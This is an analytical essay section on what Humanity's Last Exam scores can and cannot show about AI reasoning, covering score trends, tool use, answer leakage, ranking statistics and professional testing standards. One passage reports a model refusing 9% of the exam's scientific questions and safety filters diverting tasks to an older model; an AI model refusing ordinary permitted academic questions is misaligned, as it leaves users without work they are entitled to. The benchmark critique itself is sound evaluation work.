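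The division into two halves is an improvement because it makes clear that the total is not a reasoning score. But the index combines the halves, so a model with 68% overall may have scored 50% on reasoning and 86% on knowledge, or the reverse. ACT's planners created the same problem in 1973 when they proposed one score for a quantitative test that covered three skills.

Calculating separate scores would take almost no extra work, since the models have already answered the questions. It would also show whether the two halves rank models differently. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks often rank them the same way.

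### The rise from 8% to 74.2%

HLE scores have risen very quickly.

| Model | Score on HLE | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (early 2025) | 8.0% | No |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | No |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) | 74.2% | Yes |

The first score, o1's 8%, is low partly by design. o1 was one of the models used to filter the questions, so the exam consists largely of questions o1 had already got wrong. Most of its 8% probably came from questions it happened to answer correctly the second time. But DeepSeek-R1 was not used in the filter and scored only 8.5% on the questions without images, so the exam was hard for other models of that generation too.

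Tools account for another part of the rise. Web search and the ability to run code added 7.9 points to Mythos Preview's score, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, an online summary of Anthropic's tests with the same title as the original paper. If tools helped Fable 5.2 by a similar amount, its score without them would be about 66%, still some 40 points above GPT-5's.

Safety filters can also make it unclear which model a score describes. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 in June, the filters flagged about 8% of the tasks in its index, which went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, instead. Most were scientific questions from tests such as HLE. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused 9% of HLE's questions and still scored 53%, the highest score at the time. If Opus 4.8 answered the refused questions, it earned up to 9 of those 53 points. If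 the refusals were marked wrong, Fable 5 correctly answered 58% (53 / 91) of the remaining questions.

### The evidence for each claim about HLE

Sampling error hardly affects the claim that Fable 5.2 did well on these questions. With 2,500 questions, the 95% interval around 74.2% runs from about 72.5% to 75.9%. Errors in the answer key matter more, but they would have to be far more common than any audit suggests to turn 74.2% into a poor result.

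It is less certain that the model would do as well on similar questions, because HLE's questions and answers have been public since 2025. When Anthropic tested Mythos Preview with tools, it blocked websites known to discuss HLE, had another model look for copied answers, and marked those answers wrong. These measures address answers that a model looks up during the test, but not answers it learned in training.

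HLE's makers kept back a private set of questions for this purpose. But Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, which hosts the leaderboard, states that it reports no results on that set. In September 2026 the makers also moved some of these questions into HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version of the exam. Results on the questions that remain private would be the most useful addition to the evidence.

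The third claim, that the model has the named ability, has the least support. Experts wrote the questions, which is good content evidence that HLE covers difficult academic material, but the hummingbird question shows that the total score cannot measure reasoning alone. There is also little evidence about how models reach their answers. HLE's makers asked models to explain each answer but graded only the answer. They found that accuracy rose with the length of a model's output, up to about 16,000 tokens, and then fell. This pattern would fit with models using the written steps, but it could also occur if models write more on the kinds of question they are good at.

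Evidence from correlations is also limited. The Stanford AIMS Lab page covers 19 models and 1,792 questions, with results for 39% of the possible model-question pairs. That may be enough for a rough estimate of reliability, but 19 models are too few to separate reasoning from knowledge when newer models are better at both.

Fable 5.2 did well on HLE and also led on paid freelance projects. This is encouraging for the claim about other work, but one model cannot establish a correlation. Users who can't check a model's answers also need to know when to doubt them. On the Scale Labs leaderboard, the top model answered 54.8% of the questions correctly, and its stated confidence typically differed from its accuracy by 39 percentage points.

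*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) instead tested models on easy tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on single attempts, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to get all four related prompts right. Occasional independent slips would account for most of this drop, since 0.97⁴ is about 0.89. Also, 73% of the errors were in visual perception. The results are a good reason not to expect a model with a high exam score to be reliable at everything, but they provide little evidence about its reasoning.

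At most, then, this record supports a statement like "In November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, using tools, gave the expected answer to 74.2% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a public set of hard academic questions, some with faulty answer keys, that require specialist knowledge, reasoning or both." One could reasonably add that the model would probably do well on new questions of the same kind, since leaked answers can't explain AI's recent success with unsolved mathematical problems. But that prediction shouldn't include the 74.2% figure until there are results on private questions. Fable 5.2 may well reason, and the problems it has solved in physics are better evidence of that than its score on the exam.

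### The objection from cost and speed

Developers can reasonably object that benchmarks do not last long enough for this much checking. In early 2025, Phan and colleagues already thought models might pass 50% on HLE by the end of the year. Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped GPQA Diamond from its index in September because the best models had saturated it, and the following month it replaced HLE, which was less than two years old. Nature published the HLE paper almost nine months after receiving it. A study that needs 30 independent models and an outside criterion could easily finish after the benchmark has stopped being useful.

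Good benchmarks are also hard to make. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma* that it is much clearer how to raise scores than how to create meaningful benchmarks. If validation took time and money away from writing better questions, it might do more harm than good.

This is a strong objection to requiring every kind of evidence for every benchmark. But several of the checks missing for HLE would be quick and cheap:

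- The makers could publish scores on the private questions and on each half of HLE-Diamond.
- Anyone could test models on the roughly 600 multiple-choice items with the question hidden.
- Experts could read the explanations behind 100 correct answers. At one hour and $100 each, this would cost $10,000, or 2% of HLE's prize money.

Some of this work would also carry over to later versions of the exam. For example, if experts found that models often reach right answers by elimination, the makers could write fewer multiple-choice questions.

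Many people who use benchmarks only want to know which of two models does better on a test, or whether models are improving. They don't need to claim that a score shows an ability, so errors that affect every model equally matter much less to them. Suppose that two models would score 80% and 70% with a perfect answer key, but 15% of the answers in the actual key are wrong. If the models never match a wrong answer, they will score 68% and 59.5%, which narrows the gap but doesn't change the order.

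Ranking one model above another still requires evidence that both had the same tools and number of attempts, that neither had more exposure to the answers, and that the difference between their scores is larger than chance would produce. Scale Labs treats one model as better than another only if their 95% intervals do not overlap. By that rule, the five models with scores from 44.3% to 46.5% share second place. The rule is cautious because a paired comparison such as McNemar's test, which is possible when all the models answer the same questions, can detect smaller differences.

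Scores can track progress only if the questions also stay the same. HLE-Rolling has replaced some easy questions with harder ones, so a newer, better model could score lower on it than an older model did on the original exam.

A higher score on HLE also doesn't by itself show that a model reasons better. "Model A reasons better than model B" is a claim about an ability and needs the evidence in the third row of the table, while "model A scored higher than model B on HLE" needs only the evidence just described. A company that has no time to collect the third-row evidence before a launch can report which model scored higher instead.

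### Professional standards for tests

Makers of tests for people have had written standards for decades. The current American ones, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), come from three professional associations in education, psychology and measurement. They grew out of recommendations that the committee behind Cronbach and Meehl's paper drew up in 1954. Among other things, they ask test makers to:

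- state how they intend people to interpret and use the scores, and give evidence for each interpretation
- warn users about likely interpretations that nobody has evaluated
- support any claim about test takers' mental processes with theory or evidence about those processes
- report how precise the scores are

Anyone who uses a test for a new purpose becomes responsible for justifying that use.

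The HLE papers would meet some of these requirements because they state an intended interpretation, warn against others and report margins of error. Yue's statement about multi-step logical reasoning would be harder to defend, because it is about a process and HLE's makers published little evidence about how models answer.

The *Standards* are not law, although American courts and regulators have consulted them. They also can't guarantee good practice. The 1974 edition, published three years before the AAMC launched its revised test, asked test makers to present validity evidence for each inference they recommended.

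No comparable professional code binds the makers of AI benchmarks. Conference reviewers can ask for evidence of validity, and developers can follow the checklist by Bean and colleagues, but both the requests and the checklist leave developers much freedom. The European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using standardized protocols, but it does not place that duty on the people who write benchmarks.

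Benchmark makers arguably should not face a heavy burden of proof. Many are academics who give their questions away, and such a burden might discourage them. A badly written benchmark also does not deprive anyone of a place at medical school, though it can mislead a hospital that is choosing a model. The *Standards* suggest a sensible way to divide the work. Benchmark makers would have to support only the interpretation they propose, and a company that announced an HLE score as proof of reasoning would have to provide the evidence for that claim.
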